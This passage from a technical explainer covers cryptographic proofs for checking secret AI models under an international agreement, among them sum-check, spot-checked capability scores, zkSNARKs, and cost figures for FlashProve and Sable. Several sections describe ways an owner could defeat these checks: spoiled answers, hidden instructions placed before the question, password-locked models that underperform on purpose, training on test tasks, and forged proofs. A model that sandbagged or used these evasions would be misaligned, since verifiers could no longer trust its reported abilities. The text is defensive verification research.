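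A does far less work than rerunning the computation would take. Take a circuit with a trillion gates in 1,000 equal layers. A label for one of the billion gates in a layer needs about 30 bits, so sum-check over pairs of labels takes 60 rounds of three numbers each. The polynomial for the line adds 31 numbers, which brings the total to 211 per layer. Across all layers, A receives about 211,000 numbers, or 3.4 megabytes at 16 bytes each. A's work grows in proportion to the depth of the circuit and the length of the input, but only with the logarithm of the number of gates. A also has to evaluate $\mathrm{add}_i$ and $\mathrm{mult}_i$ at random points, which is quick when the wiring follows a regular pattern, as it mostly does in neural networks.

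B's running time was polynomial in the number of gates in the original protocol, and later versions reduced it to a constant multiple of the time needed to evaluate the circuit. The overhead can be even smaller for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a large network. Thaler describes a specialized protocol in which the prover multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices by any method and then does extra work proportional to only $n^2$. The usual method takes about $n^3$ steps, so for large matrices the proof adds a fraction of a percent to the prover's work.

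A longer reply doesn't make the circuit much deeper, even though a language model writes one token at a time and needs the earlier tokens to produce the next. The reply already exists by the time B has to prove anything, so B can feed the question and the whole reply through M in a single pass and prove that each token follows from the ones before it.

### The one value that depends on the weights

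The protocol ends with a claim about the input layer. For a neural network, this layer holds the weights as well as the question. To check the claim, A needs the value of the layer's extension at one random point, which A can't compute if the weights are secret.

Suppose the numbers in the small example, 0, 3, 2 and 6, are B's secret weights, and B claims that they add up to 12. In the dishonest run above, B's lies led to the claim that $g(10,7)=84$. A caught B only because it could compute $g(10,7)$ for itself. If A had to ask B for the value, B would answer 84 and A would accept the false sum. A doesn't need to know the polynomial until this last step, so the earlier rounds of sum-check work with secret weights, but they prove nothing unless A has an independent way to check the last value.

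B therefore has to publish a commitment to the weights before A sends its first challenge, and then prove that the stated value is the one that the committed weights give. Opening a few chunks of a hash tree is not enough, because the value depends on every weight:

$$g(10,7) = 54 \cdot 0 \;-\; 63 \cdot 3 \;-\; 60 \cdot 2 \;+\; 70 \cdot 6 = 111$$

The multipliers come from the challenges 10 and 7. Cryptographers have designed polynomial commitments to let an owner prove the value of a committed polynomial at any point the verifier picks.

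A polynomial commitment also saves A much work. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a verifier who can look up values of the input's extension needs time that depends only on the circuit's depth and the logarithm of its size, so A would not have to read 70 billion weights even if they were public. But the whole protocol becomes an argument, because B could lie about the last value if it could break the commitment.

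### A proof for a model with 32 billion weights

*zkComposer* notes that modern systems for proving machine-learning computations use GKR. The largest burden now falls on B. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported sum-check proofs for three open-weight language models with 30 to 33 billion weights, using commitments built from hash trees. A single graphics processor took 92.5 seconds to prove a run of 4,096 tokens for one of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, at a cost of about 6 cents at public prices. Across the models and lengths tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it certified. One processor core could check a proof in 19 to 56 seconds.

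With that much overhead, B would not prove every answer M gives. If A picked one answer in a thousand at random for B to prove, after B had committed to all of them, the proofs would add about 5% to B's computation. A would quickly catch B if it often substituted another model for M, but would probably miss a handful of false answers.

B can also produce such a proof without A present. In the Fiat-Shamir transformation, B computes each challenge by hashing the messages so far, so it can't know the challenge until it has fixed its message. Anyone can check the proof later, which would help a state show third parties that it was valid. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), which applies GKR to language models, stresses that every challenge must depend on the entire preceding transcript. B can still try one message after another until the hash produces a challenge that lets a false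 proof pass. If each attempt succeeded with probability 2/97, about 50 attempts would be enough. Solberg bounds the error at $2^{-103}$, so B would need about $10^{31}$ attempts to cheat.

The proofs are about an altered version of each model. Ordinary chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order they add numbers in, so the same model can give slightly different answers on different machines. Solberg replaced each model with a function on whole numbers that fixes every rounding step. On a standard set of text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. For the other two models, scores on two common tests stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. B would have to use the whole-number version in its daily work for the proofs to apply to the model it runs.

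B could not use Sable in its present form for a secret model, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them.

### What such a proof certifies

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced this output from this input under these rules, so the wording of the statement being proved matters. Solberg's statement includes the rule for when a reply ends, since B could otherwise cut off an answer after its first sentence and prove the shortened version. It also covers the complete input. Otherwise, B could put hidden instructions before A's question, such as an order to fail, and give a valid proof that M had failed.

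When A checks the 35% limit through query access alone, B can spoil M's answers before they reach A. Requiring proofs prevents this, because B would have no valid proof for a spoiled answer. When the scoring rule is a program, B can prove the score as well. But B could still hide M's abilities behind a password, and the proofs would be valid because M really would fail without it.

A proof that M produced an output does not show that the output is true, safe or wise. If M recommends opening a valve at a chemical plant, B can prove that M made the recommendation, but not that opening the valve is safe. To prove that, B would need a program that decides whether advice is safe, and the proof would be only as reliable as that program.

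When nobody can write a verifier by hand, some researchers try to train one. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), a strong neural network argues for an answer, and a weaker one learns from labelled examples how to question it and when to accept its answer. One of their tasks is to decide whether a piece of code does what a plain-language description asks for. Hammond and Adam-Day would ideally minimise the verifier's worst error over all inputs, but training can measure errors only on the available examples.

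*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold against every prover from those that hold on average over a set of tasks. One method it reviews, Self-Proving Models, trains only the prover and keeps a fixed, hand-written verifier that must be sound against any prover. A trained verifier has no such guarantee, and a state with B's resources could search for arguments that fool it.

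## Proofs about average behaviour

To check B's claim about M's average without help, A would have to score about 2,950 answers. At an hour per answer, that would take an expert a year and a half. B has experts too, but A has no reason to trust their scores. Interactive proofs let A use B's scores while checking only a few hundred of them.

### Is the model close to the best of its kind?

Early work in this area addressed a slightly different problem, the one facing the buyer in the opening example. The buyer can measure a model's 80% accuracy with a few thousand examples, but finding out whether 80% is good is harder, because another model of the same kind might have reached 95%. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC verification for this problem. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theoretical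 model of learning from examples.

Let $H$ be a family of models and $L_D(h)$ the share of examples from $D$ that model $h$ gets wrong. The verifier wants a model whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the family:

$$L_D(h) \le \inf_{h' \in H} L_D(h') + \varepsilon$$

If the prover is honest, the verifier must end up with such a model with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the prover cheats in any way, the verifier must, with the same probability, either reject or end up with such a model. The method is useful if the verifier needs far fewer labelled examples than learning a model from scratch, which takes a number proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$. Here $d$ is the family's VC dimension, the measure of richness that appeared in the backdoor game.

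For some families, checking takes much less data than learning. One example is the family of loan rules that approve everyone above some income cutoff. Suppose 10% of applicants earn under $20,000 and repay their loans, while another 10% earn over $50,000 and default. A cutoff of $20,000 or more refuses everyone in the poorer group, and a lower cutoff approves everyone in the richer one. Every rule in the family is therefore wrong about at least 10% of applicants. A seller can point out the two groups, and the buyer can check their sizes with a small sample.

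Now suppose each of $d$ towns has its own cutoff. The seller lists two groups for every town, and the buyer must check whether the whole list is nearly right. Goldwasser and colleagues show that about $\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The buyer can use coincidences, because among $d$ equally common towns, two examples from the same town start to turn up after about $\sqrt{d}$ draws, and a false list changes how often this happens. For a million towns, the buyer needs on the order of a thousand examples instead of a million. The guarantee is a little weaker than the definition above, because it allows twice the best error plus $\varepsilon$.

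For other families, checking a model takes almost as many examples as learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a family with about $d^2$ possible inputs, where every model answers "no" to exactly half of them. Suppose the right answer is always "yes". The best model is then the one whose "no" inputs come up least often, so the buyer has to find out which inputs are rare. This takes about $d$ examples, whatever the seller says. The result assumes that the buyer must end up with a model from the family.

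Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that no family allows a saving much larger than the one for the towns. The verifier always needs a number of examples at least proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows $D$ completely. Their proof uses $d$ equally common inputs on which the family can produce every pattern of answers. In one case the labels are fair coin flips, so every model is wrong half the time. In the other, each input has a preferred label that is slightly more likely, so some model does better by $\varepsilon$. A single label from a new input looks the same in both cases. Only repeated inputs provide evidence, and repeats are rare until the verifier has drawn about $\sqrt{d}$ examples.

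If $d$ is roughly the number of weights, the bound for a model with 70 billion weights and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is about 100 million examples, ignoring constant factors. A could not collect that many expert-scored answers, so it is unlikely to be able to verify in this way that B has shared the best model its methods could produce.

### Spot-checking the owner's scores

The 35% limit is easier to check, because it concerns only M's own rate and not the best rate that some other model could reach. The richness of M's family no longer matters. Couteau and colleagues treat such claims with interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a small part of a very long record and has to reject only claims that are far from true. Here the record is the list of M's scores on every possible task. For the 35% limit, their simplest protocol works like this:

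1. A draws $m$ tasks from $D$ and sends them to B.
2. B runs M on all of them, scores the answers and sends A the list of scores.
3. A rejects if the average of the list is above 32.5%.
4. A picks $k$ entries at random, scores M's answers to those tasks itself, and rejects if any of its scores differs from B's.

Suppose M really solves more than 35% of the tasks. If A draws

$$m = \frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{g^2}$$

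tasks, M's rate on the sample is within $g/4$, or 1.25 points, of its overall rate, except with probability $\delta$. M therefore solves more than 33.75% of the sample. B's list must show 32.5% or less to pass step 3, so at least 1.25% of its entries must be false. The chance that A's $k$ checks all miss them is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{g}{4}\right)^k \le e^{-gk/4}$$

The protocol needs on the order of $1/g$ evaluations by A and $1/g^2$ by B. For $g = 0.05$, that means 20 and 400, ignoring constant factors. If A allows a 2.5% chance of an unlucky sample and a 2.5% chance that the checks miss, the actual numbers are about 295 and 14,000. A is then right at least 95% of the time, as in the test of 2,950 tasks, but scores only a tenth as many answers, which would take an expert less than two months. A can also shift more work to B. If B scores 88,000 tasks, the sampling error shrinks to half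 a percentage point, and with a stricter threshold in step 3, A needs only about 90 checks.

In step 4, A must know that the answers it scores come from M. B should therefore commit to its weights beforehand and attach a proof of computation to each answer that A checks. At the speed Sable reached for a model with 32 billion weights, 295 proofs would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, and proofs for all 14,000 answers would take 15 days.

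The same idea works for other claims. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies it to estimates of how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, using spot checks to cut the verifier's work from order $1/\varepsilon^3$ to order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### Why neither side can do much less

Couteau and colleagues prove that both task counts grow as slowly as possible. For example, a second model might solve every task that M, which complies, solves, plus another 7.5% of the tasks, scattered at random. B can answer for this model exactly as it would for M, so A notices the difference only if it happens to score one of the extra tasks itself. A must therefore score a number of tasks at least proportional to $1/g$. Together, A and B must score a number at least proportional to $1/g^2$, because otherwise A could play both parts and measure the rate alone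 with fewer tasks than sampling requires.

They also prove that false alarms are unavoidable unless the two sides evaluate a substantial share of all possible tasks. To never reject a true claim, A would have to reject only when the scores it had seen ruled out an average of 30%, and a few thousand scores out of billions can never do that. But false alarms can be extremely rare, because an honest B always passes the spot checks and only an unlucky sample can cause one. If a model's true rate is 30%, the chance that it scores above 32.5% on a sample of 14,000 tasks is less than one in ten million.

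### Fresh tasks and generated tasks

B can't supply the 14,000 tasks, because it would choose ones that M fails. If the tasks must come from the real world, such as problems that chemists have recently met in their work, A has to collect all 14,000 even though it scores only 295 of them.

Couteau and colleagues prove that B's help cannot reduce the required number of fresh tasks below order $1/g^2$, unless the rates in question are close to 0% or 100%. If two populations of tasks differ only in the share that M can solve, B can behave the same way for both. A's only evidence is then how often solvable tasks turn up in its own sample, so A must rely on ordinary sampling. The theorem describes how the required number of fresh tasks grows as the gap shrinks. For the 35% limit and a 5% chance of error, it rules out only samples of fewer than about 34 tasks.

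A has less to send and compute if a program generates the tasks from random numbers. A then sends B a short seed, from which both sides can work out the same 14,000 tasks, and A generates only the ones it checks. Instead of sending the list of scores, B can state the total, then the totals for the two halves of the list. A checks that these add up, picks a half at random and repeats the step, reaching a single task after about 14 rounds. If B's total is wrong by 1.25% of the number of tasks, each descent has at least a 1.25% chance of ending at a false score or at totals that don't add up. A descent's worst-case chance of catching the error is therefore at least as high as a spot check's.

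A public lottery could also supply the seed, as long as the draw comes after B has fixed its model and the states have fixed the scoring rules. B would run M on the tasks once, and every state in the agreement could then make its own spot checks. The same sample can be used for many rules, and going from one rule to 100 increases the required size only from about 14,000 tasks to 29,000, although B still has to score the answers under each rule.

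However, the result covers only generated tasks. Let $\tau$ be the total variation distance between generated and real tasks, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of tasks. M's rate on real tasks can differ from its rate on generated ones by up to $\tau$, so a $\tau$ of 5 points would use up A's whole tolerance gap. The difference can be larger within a small group of tasks. If nerve-agent tasks make up 10% of the generated tasks and $\tau$ is 2 points, M's success rate on real nerve-agent tasks could differ from its rate on generated ones by as much as 20 points. The protocol doesn't measure $\tau$, and measuring it may take many real tasks.

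### When the two sides' judges disagree

A program gives A and B the same score for the same answer, but human experts may not. Couteau and colleagues allow the two sides' scores to differ completely on a share $\rho$ of the tasks and by at most $\gamma$ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most $\kappa = \rho + (1-\rho)\gamma$, and the usable gap shrinks to

$$\eta = g - 2\kappa$$

The disagreement counts twice because it can raise the rate of a compliant model and lower the rate of a forbidden one. If $\kappa$ is 1%, A's experts might measure 31% for a model that B's experts measure at 30%, and 34% for one that B's experts measure at 35%, which reduces the gap from 5 points to 3.

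A single mismatch no longer proves that B cheated, so A has to count mismatches. The table shows how many checks A needs when scores are yes-or-no, B's list shows 30%, and the list is long enough to make sampling error negligible. With that many checks, the chance that an honest B fails is at most about 2.5%, and so is the chance that a dishonest B passes.

| Average disagreement | Usable gap | Mismatches if B is honest | Mismatches if M is over the limit | Checks by A |
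|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | None | At least 5% | 72 |
| 1% | 3 points | At most 1% | At least 4% | About 400 |
| 2% | 1 point | At most 2% | At least 3% | About 3,700 |
| 2.5% or more | None | The two ranges meet or overlap | The two ranges meet or overlap | No number is enough |

The general formula that Couteau and colleagues prove requires more checks than the calculation behind the table. For 1% disagreement, it requires about 7,300, only slightly fewer than the 8,200 answers A would have to score without B's help. Reducing the number much further at this level of disagreement depends on a tighter calculation like the one behind the table.

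They prove that no protocol works for yes-or-no scores when the gap is smaller than twice the disagreement, whatever resources the two sides have. Suppose the experts can disagree on 3% of the tasks and A's experts measure a rate of 33%. The rate according to B's experts could be 30%, which is allowed, or 36%, which is not, and A would see the same evidence in both cases.

The protocol also certifies the rate according to B's judges, and it assumes the limit on disagreement holds. B has a motive to choose judges who rarely count a task as solved. Before any test, the two states could have their experts score the same answers from a public model to measure how much they disagree, but B's experts might be stricter when scoring M's answers.

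### Two competing provers

A verifier may need only one check if a second prover helps. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a weak verifier who must decide which of two models makes fewer errors. Two provers help the verifier, who knows that at least one of them is honest but not which.

In the simplest protocol, the verifier sends both provers a sample of inputs, and each prover reports the two models' answers and the correct answers. Any value the provers agree on must be right, because one of them is honest. If they disagree anywhere, the verifier checks one disputed value itself to find out who lied, then uses the other prover's values for the whole sample.

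Sampling is not enough if both models are almost always right, for example if one errs on one input in a billion and the other on two. The verifier then needs a sample from the rare inputs on which the models disagree. To establish how many of these there are, one prover states the total and the number in each half of the input space. The other prover points to a half with a false count, if there is one, and they repeat the process on that half until a single input is left for the verifier to check. Similar steps let the verifier pick one of the disputed inputs at random. With a single prover, the verifier would need the correct answer for almost every possible input to reach the same precision.

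The provers' work in this high-precision protocol can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Canetti and colleagues show that, assuming problems such as 3-SAT are exponentially hard, no general protocol can avoid this, even if everyone can read the models' code. However, they give an efficient version for very simple models that depend on only a few known parts of the input.

The assumption about honesty is a strong one between states. Canetti and colleagues expect the guarantees to hold even if both provers are self-interested, as long as they want opposite verdicts, and they point to a commercial system that uses a related protocol in this way. But if the provers collude, they can report the same false values, and the verifier has no disagreement to check. A would need a second prover that was B's rival and could also run M, and B would not let a rival run M. A third state could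 at most compete with B over the scoring. Even then, if A happened to check the one answer that the honest side had scored wrongly, it would go on to trust the dishonest side.

### Rare inputs and changing models

An average gives very little information about rare inputs. Suppose B falsifies 14 of the 14,000 entries in its list. A's 295 checks would miss all of them about 74% of the time. The falsified entries would change the average by only 0.1 percentage points, so they would almost certainly not change A's verdict on the 35% limit. But those 14 entries could be the only tasks on which M designed a working nerve agent. A therefore cannot use the protocol to check an absence claim. A model that needs a password to show its full ability would also pass as easily as it does in an ordinary test.

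The protocol also assumes that M stays the same throughout. Couteau and colleagues' framework does not cover an owner who can change the model after learning the test tasks. B could use the 14,000 tasks to train M to fail more of them and then score the altered model honestly, and every spot check would match. The commitment and proofs that A needs for step 4 also prevent this, as long as B commits before A sends the tasks. If M is updated, A needs fresh tasks as well as a new commitment, because B could have trained the new version on the old tasks.

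## Proving a claim without revealing the model

B's commitment hides the weights, but proving a claim about them can reveal some information. In the small sum-check example, where the secret weights were 0, 3, 2 and 6, an honest B first sent the line $5X+3$. Its value at $X=0$ is the sum of the first two weights, so A learned part of the secret from this first message. A zero-knowledge proof convinces A that the claim is true without revealing anything else.

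### The simulator

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined "nothing else" in the paper that introduced interactive proofs. A learns nothing from a conversation if A could have written a transcript that looks the same without B's help. To show that a protocol is zero-knowledge, a theorist has to describe a program, the simulator, that writes such transcripts without knowing the secret. A simulator must exist for every efficient verifier $V$, including one that breaks the rules to fish for information. For every true statement $x$, it must satisfy

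$$\mathrm{View}_V(x) \approx \mathrm{Sim}_V(x)$$

The left side is everything $V$ sees in the real conversation, the right side is the simulator's output, and $\approx$ means no efficient test can tell them apart.

Suppose B claims to know how to colour a map with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. B and A repeat this round many times:

1. B swaps the three colours around at random and commits to the colour of each region separately.
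2. A picks a border at random.
3. B opens the commitments for the two regions that share the border, and A checks that their colours differ.

If the map has 100 borders and no valid colouring exists, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, so A has at least a 1% chance of catching B in each round. After 2,000 rounds, B's chance of escaping is at most about two in a billion.

An honest B reveals only two different colours in random order, and the next swap prevents A from combining them with later answers. The simulator imitates this by guessing which border A will pick. It gives the two regions on that border different random colours, commits to arbitrary colours everywhere else, and discards the round if the guess was wrong. After about 100 attempts, it produces a round that A cannot tell from a real one, because the unopened commitments hide their contents.

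The simulator can fake a round only because it can discard failed attempts, which B cannot do in a live conversation. But A's record of the conversation does not prove anything to anyone else, because A could have faked it. If A wants evidence to show the UN Security Council, the challenges have to come from a public lottery or from a hash of B's messages.

### Which claims have such a proof

In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if one-way functions exist. Their proof is based on the map game. Map colouring is NP-complete, so B can turn any statement with short, quickly checkable evidence into a map, and the evidence into a colouring of that map. One-way functions are enough to build the commitments that the game uses.

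For an identity claim, the evidence is the weights. The statement is that some weights $W$ and random strings hash to the published root, and that $M_W(x, r) = y$. Anyone with the weights and strings could check this by hashing them and running the model, so the theorem applies.

A claim about a score also qualifies if a program does the scoring. B can prove that the committed model scores at most 32.5% on 14,000 given tasks without revealing the exact score or any of the answers, which might include instructions for making a nerve agent. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea for commercial models, whose buyers usually have to trust the developer's benchmark results.

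Absence claims have no known short evidence. A later theorem extends zero knowledge to every statement that has an interactive proof, but B would still have to do an impossible amount of work to prove an absence claim. The theorem doesn't help with the no-other-model claim, because that claim isn't about any committed object.

A needs proof that B knows weights that match the root and produce the answer, not just that such weights exist. The root has 256 bits and the weights have more than a trillion, so a vast number of weight files share each root, and for almost any answer, some of those files would produce it. Cryptographers call the guarantee that B knows the weights knowledge soundness. They establish it by showing that a program able to restart B's prover with different challenges could work out the weights from its replies. Since B can't find two files with the same root, those weights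 must be the ones it committed to.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking commercial AI services, requires knowledge soundness for a similar reason. Its proofs show that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which chip performed it, so A can't learn from a proof of this kind where B ran M.

### Turning a network into equations

Translating M into a map would be hopelessly slow. Practical systems instead describe the computation with equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. Take the unit from the opening example, with inputs 2 and 0.5 and weights 0.4 and −0.6. B multiplies every number by ten to remove the fractions, and writes one constraint for each operation:

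$$v = 4\cdot 20 - 6\cdot 5, \qquad v = 10q + r, \qquad u = \max(0, q)$$

The first gives $v=50$. The second divides by ten and rounds down, which gives $q=5$ with remainder $r=0$. The third replaces negative numbers with zero, so $u=5$, which stands for 0.5.

The equations hold only modulo the prime. Modulo 97, $q=34$ and $r=1$ also satisfy the second equation, because 341 and 50 leave the same remainder, so B could "prove" that the unit's output was 3.4. To prevent this, the system must also check that $r$ lies between 0 and 9 and that $q$ lies in a short range, such as −3 to 5. Solberg uses a prime of about two billion, and a single sum in a large model can reach a quarter of that, so every step needs its own proven bounds.

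Additions and multiplications are a clumsy way to express range checks, rounding and exponentials. For these, provers use a public table of permitted values, such as every valid pair of an input and its output. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, uses 16-bit tables, which have 65,536 entries, while Solberg's single table has about 67 million rows. To check many lookups at once, B states how many times $m_j$ it used each row $t_j$. A then tests one equation at a random point $z$, where the $a_i$ are the values B looked up:

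$$\sum_i \frac{1}{z-a_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{z-t_j}$$

If B looked up 2, 2 and 5, both sides equal $2/(z-2) + 1/(z-5)$. A value that isn't in the table adds a fraction to the left side that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ at almost every $z$. The exception is when B looks up such a value exactly $p$ times, where $p$ is the prime, because $p$ equal fractions add up to zero modulo $p$. Large models can make enough lookups for this to happen. A run of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-weight model needs about 700 billion, so Solberg splits them into batches smaller than $p$.

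### From equations to a zkSNARK

Once B has the equations, it can prove that all of them hold with a zkSNARK, a short, non-interactive zero-knowledge argument that is quick to check. Many recent zkSNARKs use a Reed–Solomon code, which spreads each number over a longer list. Suppose two of B's secret weights are 3 and 8. B draws the line through them, $5X+3$, and lists its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 8, 13 and 18. If B changes the 8 to a 9, the list becomes 3, 9, 15 and 21, so three of its four entries change. When a list is encoded at twice its original length, changing one number changes more than half the encoded entries. B commits to the encoded list with a hash tree and opens a few random entries. Separate tests confirm that the list is close to a valid encoding.

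Opened entries would reveal the weights, so B adds a random multiple $s$ of a term that is zero at 0 and 1:

$$f(X) = 5X + 3 + s\,X(X-1)$$

The weights are still at 0 and 1, which B never opens. At 2, the list now contains $13+2s$, which is equally likely to be any number modulo 97 and tells A nothing. If B also opens the entry at 3, which is $18+6s$, A can cancel $s$:

$$3f(2) - f(3) = 21$$

This is three times the second weight minus the first, so A has learned a relation between them. With two random terms, B could safely open two entries, but the hidden randomness eventually runs out. Solberg reports that one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests in FlashProve, a zkSNARK system for language models that Anthropic released in November 2026. At 24 requests per batch, B would have to commit again after about 16.5 million requests.

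### What A still learns

A zero-knowledge proof still reveals the claim being proved. If B proves that M gave 14,000 particular answers, A can train its own model on them. Companies already accuse rivals of copying models this way, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. B can prevent such copying by proving only the score and keeping the answers secret.

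The architecture is harder to hide, because A normally needs to know the equations to check the proof, and they show how many layers M has and how its units connect. In principle, B could keep the architecture secret by using equations general enough for any model up to some maximum size, but B would then have to do the computation needed for a proof about the largest model allowed. Song wants to hide a model's depth, width and number formats behind public upper limits, but the current design still fixes the rough dimensions of ordinary models. A state that fears leaking a ten-kilobyte description of its methods might refuse to disclose even those dimensions.

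A could also learn about M from how long a proof takes, how large it is, or whether B fails to produce one. Failures would be common if B served M in ordinary floating-point arithmetic but generated proofs from a whole-number copy. FlashProve's whole-number model differs from the 16-bit original on the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If these differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout, even at the lower rate. Whether a proof fails also depends on numbers inside the model. Song argues that any failure rate above zero caused by such differences lets an observer tell two hidden models apart after enough queries. B could avoid both the frequent failures and this leak by serving the whole-number version.

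Song's alternative leaves the served model unchanged and proves random samples of its actual computation, within the rounding error expected from its chips. This suits a customer worried about being served a cheaper model, but it does little to protect A from spoiled answers. At the default settings, a provider can replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass, and B could make a correct answer wrong by changing one digit. Lowering the limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. The fastest version also lacks a finished simulator, so nobody has yet proved that it is zero-knowledge. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a reply from a model with 0.6 billion weights.

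### From image classifiers to 400 billion weights

Work on proofs for neural networks began with image classifiers. In 2021 zkCNN adapted sum-check to convolutions, the operation that such networks repeat across an image. Language models needed much larger proofs. Wang calculates that one pass through GPT-2 Small, with only 124 million weights, takes more than a billion constraints when written as a single circuit. By 2024 zkLLM could prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed *zkGPT*, a faster system for smaller models that can prove a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) translated the DeepSeek model into a provable form and kept the proof the same size regardless of the computation's length.

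A system called VerInf then produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) reports VerInf's performance, which was far from practical. FlashProve produced proofs for the same model much faster, though on a more powerful machine. The table compares both systems with Solberg's Sable, which does not hide the weights.

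| | VerInf | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Tokens in the run | 1,000 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Machine | One DGX Spark, a desktop computer | One H100, a data-centre GPU | One RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU |
| Time to prove | 14.3 hours | About 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds |
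| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB | About 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |

FlashProve benefits from Maverick being a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token (about 17 billion of Maverick's 400 billion). *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the prover's work grows with the number of weights used per token, not the total. The prover can run on a single GPU because it loads the weights in segments from the computer's main memory, of which it needs about 290 GB. It processes about 110 tokens a second in batches of 24, but a request on its own runs at only 17 tokens a second and takes about a minute.

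The commitment takes 39 minutes and is made once per model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much as the normal system at its heaviest tested load.

### What one proof covers

The prover processes 110 tokens a second but certifies far fewer. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default takes a window of up to 1,024 tokens and certifies only the next token. That token must be the one to which the model assigns the highest probability (greedy decoding). Certifying every token of a 300-token reply this way would take B 300 proofs and about 45 minutes of GPU time.

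An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply with one proof, but it tests each token by a looser standard than greedy choice. Where that standard allows several tokens, B might choose the one most likely to lead M to a wrong answer. A cooperative company has little reason to exploit the looser standard.

Greedy decoding is acceptable for a test if the two states write it into the scoring rule. But it gives the same reply to the same question every time, so it can't show how often M succeeds within ten attempts. That would require random sampling, which FlashProve does not check. Sable checks it using a random seed fixed in the statement. FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply as if it were complete, so the agreement would have to void any reply without a proper ending.

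For dangerous tasks, the length limit matters more. The question and the reply must fit within 1,024 tokens, about 800 words. Recent models may reason for tens of thousands of words before answering, and an agent's run can be longer still. Solberg has proved runs of up to 16,384 tokens. However, attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, already accounts for about half the work at that length, and the work it requires grows with the square of the length.

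### The cost of proving 1% of traffic

Suppose B proves a random 1% of M's replies separately. Each proof takes 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time, so this adds 72% to 94% to B's total, and a service running on 1,000 GPUs would need 720 to 940 more. Song describes this baseline as the time the model takes to read a text in a single pass. If that is right, the percentage increase would be smaller for a service that writes long replies, because writing a text one token at a time takes more GPU time than reading it.

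A would miss a single false reply 99% of the time, but would miss all 300 false replies only about 5% of the time. The chance of detection depends on the number of false replies rather than their share of the traffic, so a busy service can prove far fewer than 1% of its replies. If M gives ten million replies a day and B proves one in 10,000, B produces 1,000 proofs, which take about two and a half GPU-hours and 19 GB of storage and add less than 1% to GPU time. A can check them in about six hours on one processor thread, at 21 seconds each. If B used another model for 0.3% of that day's replies, A would have a 95% chance of detecting it.

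The score claim takes even less computation to prove. Proving the 295 answers that A spot-checks in the test of the 35% limit would take about 45 minutes on one H100, and proving all 14,000 would take a day and a half. These figures assume short answers and the looser standard for tokens.

Companies have their own reasons to pay for such proofs. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, highlights proof of which model version is running as both feasible and commercially useful. Such a proof can show that the running model is the one evaluators tested, and it helps developers detect tampering by their own staff. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that these proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Trusted hardware would add much less to the cost of each reply, but A would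 have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### What soundness depends on

The short proofs that make all this practical are arguments, so they are sound only if some computation is too hard for B. FlashProve relies on hash functions, and Razzaq reports that Anthropic thinks it would stay secure against quantum computers. zkLLM instead uses a commitment based on elliptic curves. It is easy to add a point $P$ on such a curve to itself $k$ times, but recovering $k$ from the result appears to be very hard. If B could solve this discrete logarithm problem quickly, B could open its commitment to whatever values would make a false proof pass.

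Soundness also depends on the Fiat-Shamir transformation, in which a hash function supplies A's challenges. Security proofs treat the hash function's outputs as random. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that this assumption can fail for a standard argument built on GKR. For any hash function, they can construct a circuit about which B can prove a false statement. The circuit computes the hash function, so it can compute the challenge in advance. They can also add this flaw to any circuit without changing its outputs.

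The attack requires control over the circuit. An ordinary language model's architecture does not contain a hash function, so A is safer if the architecture is public and standard. If B hides the architecture, it may be able to carry out the attack, so this secrecy can weaken the proof's soundness.

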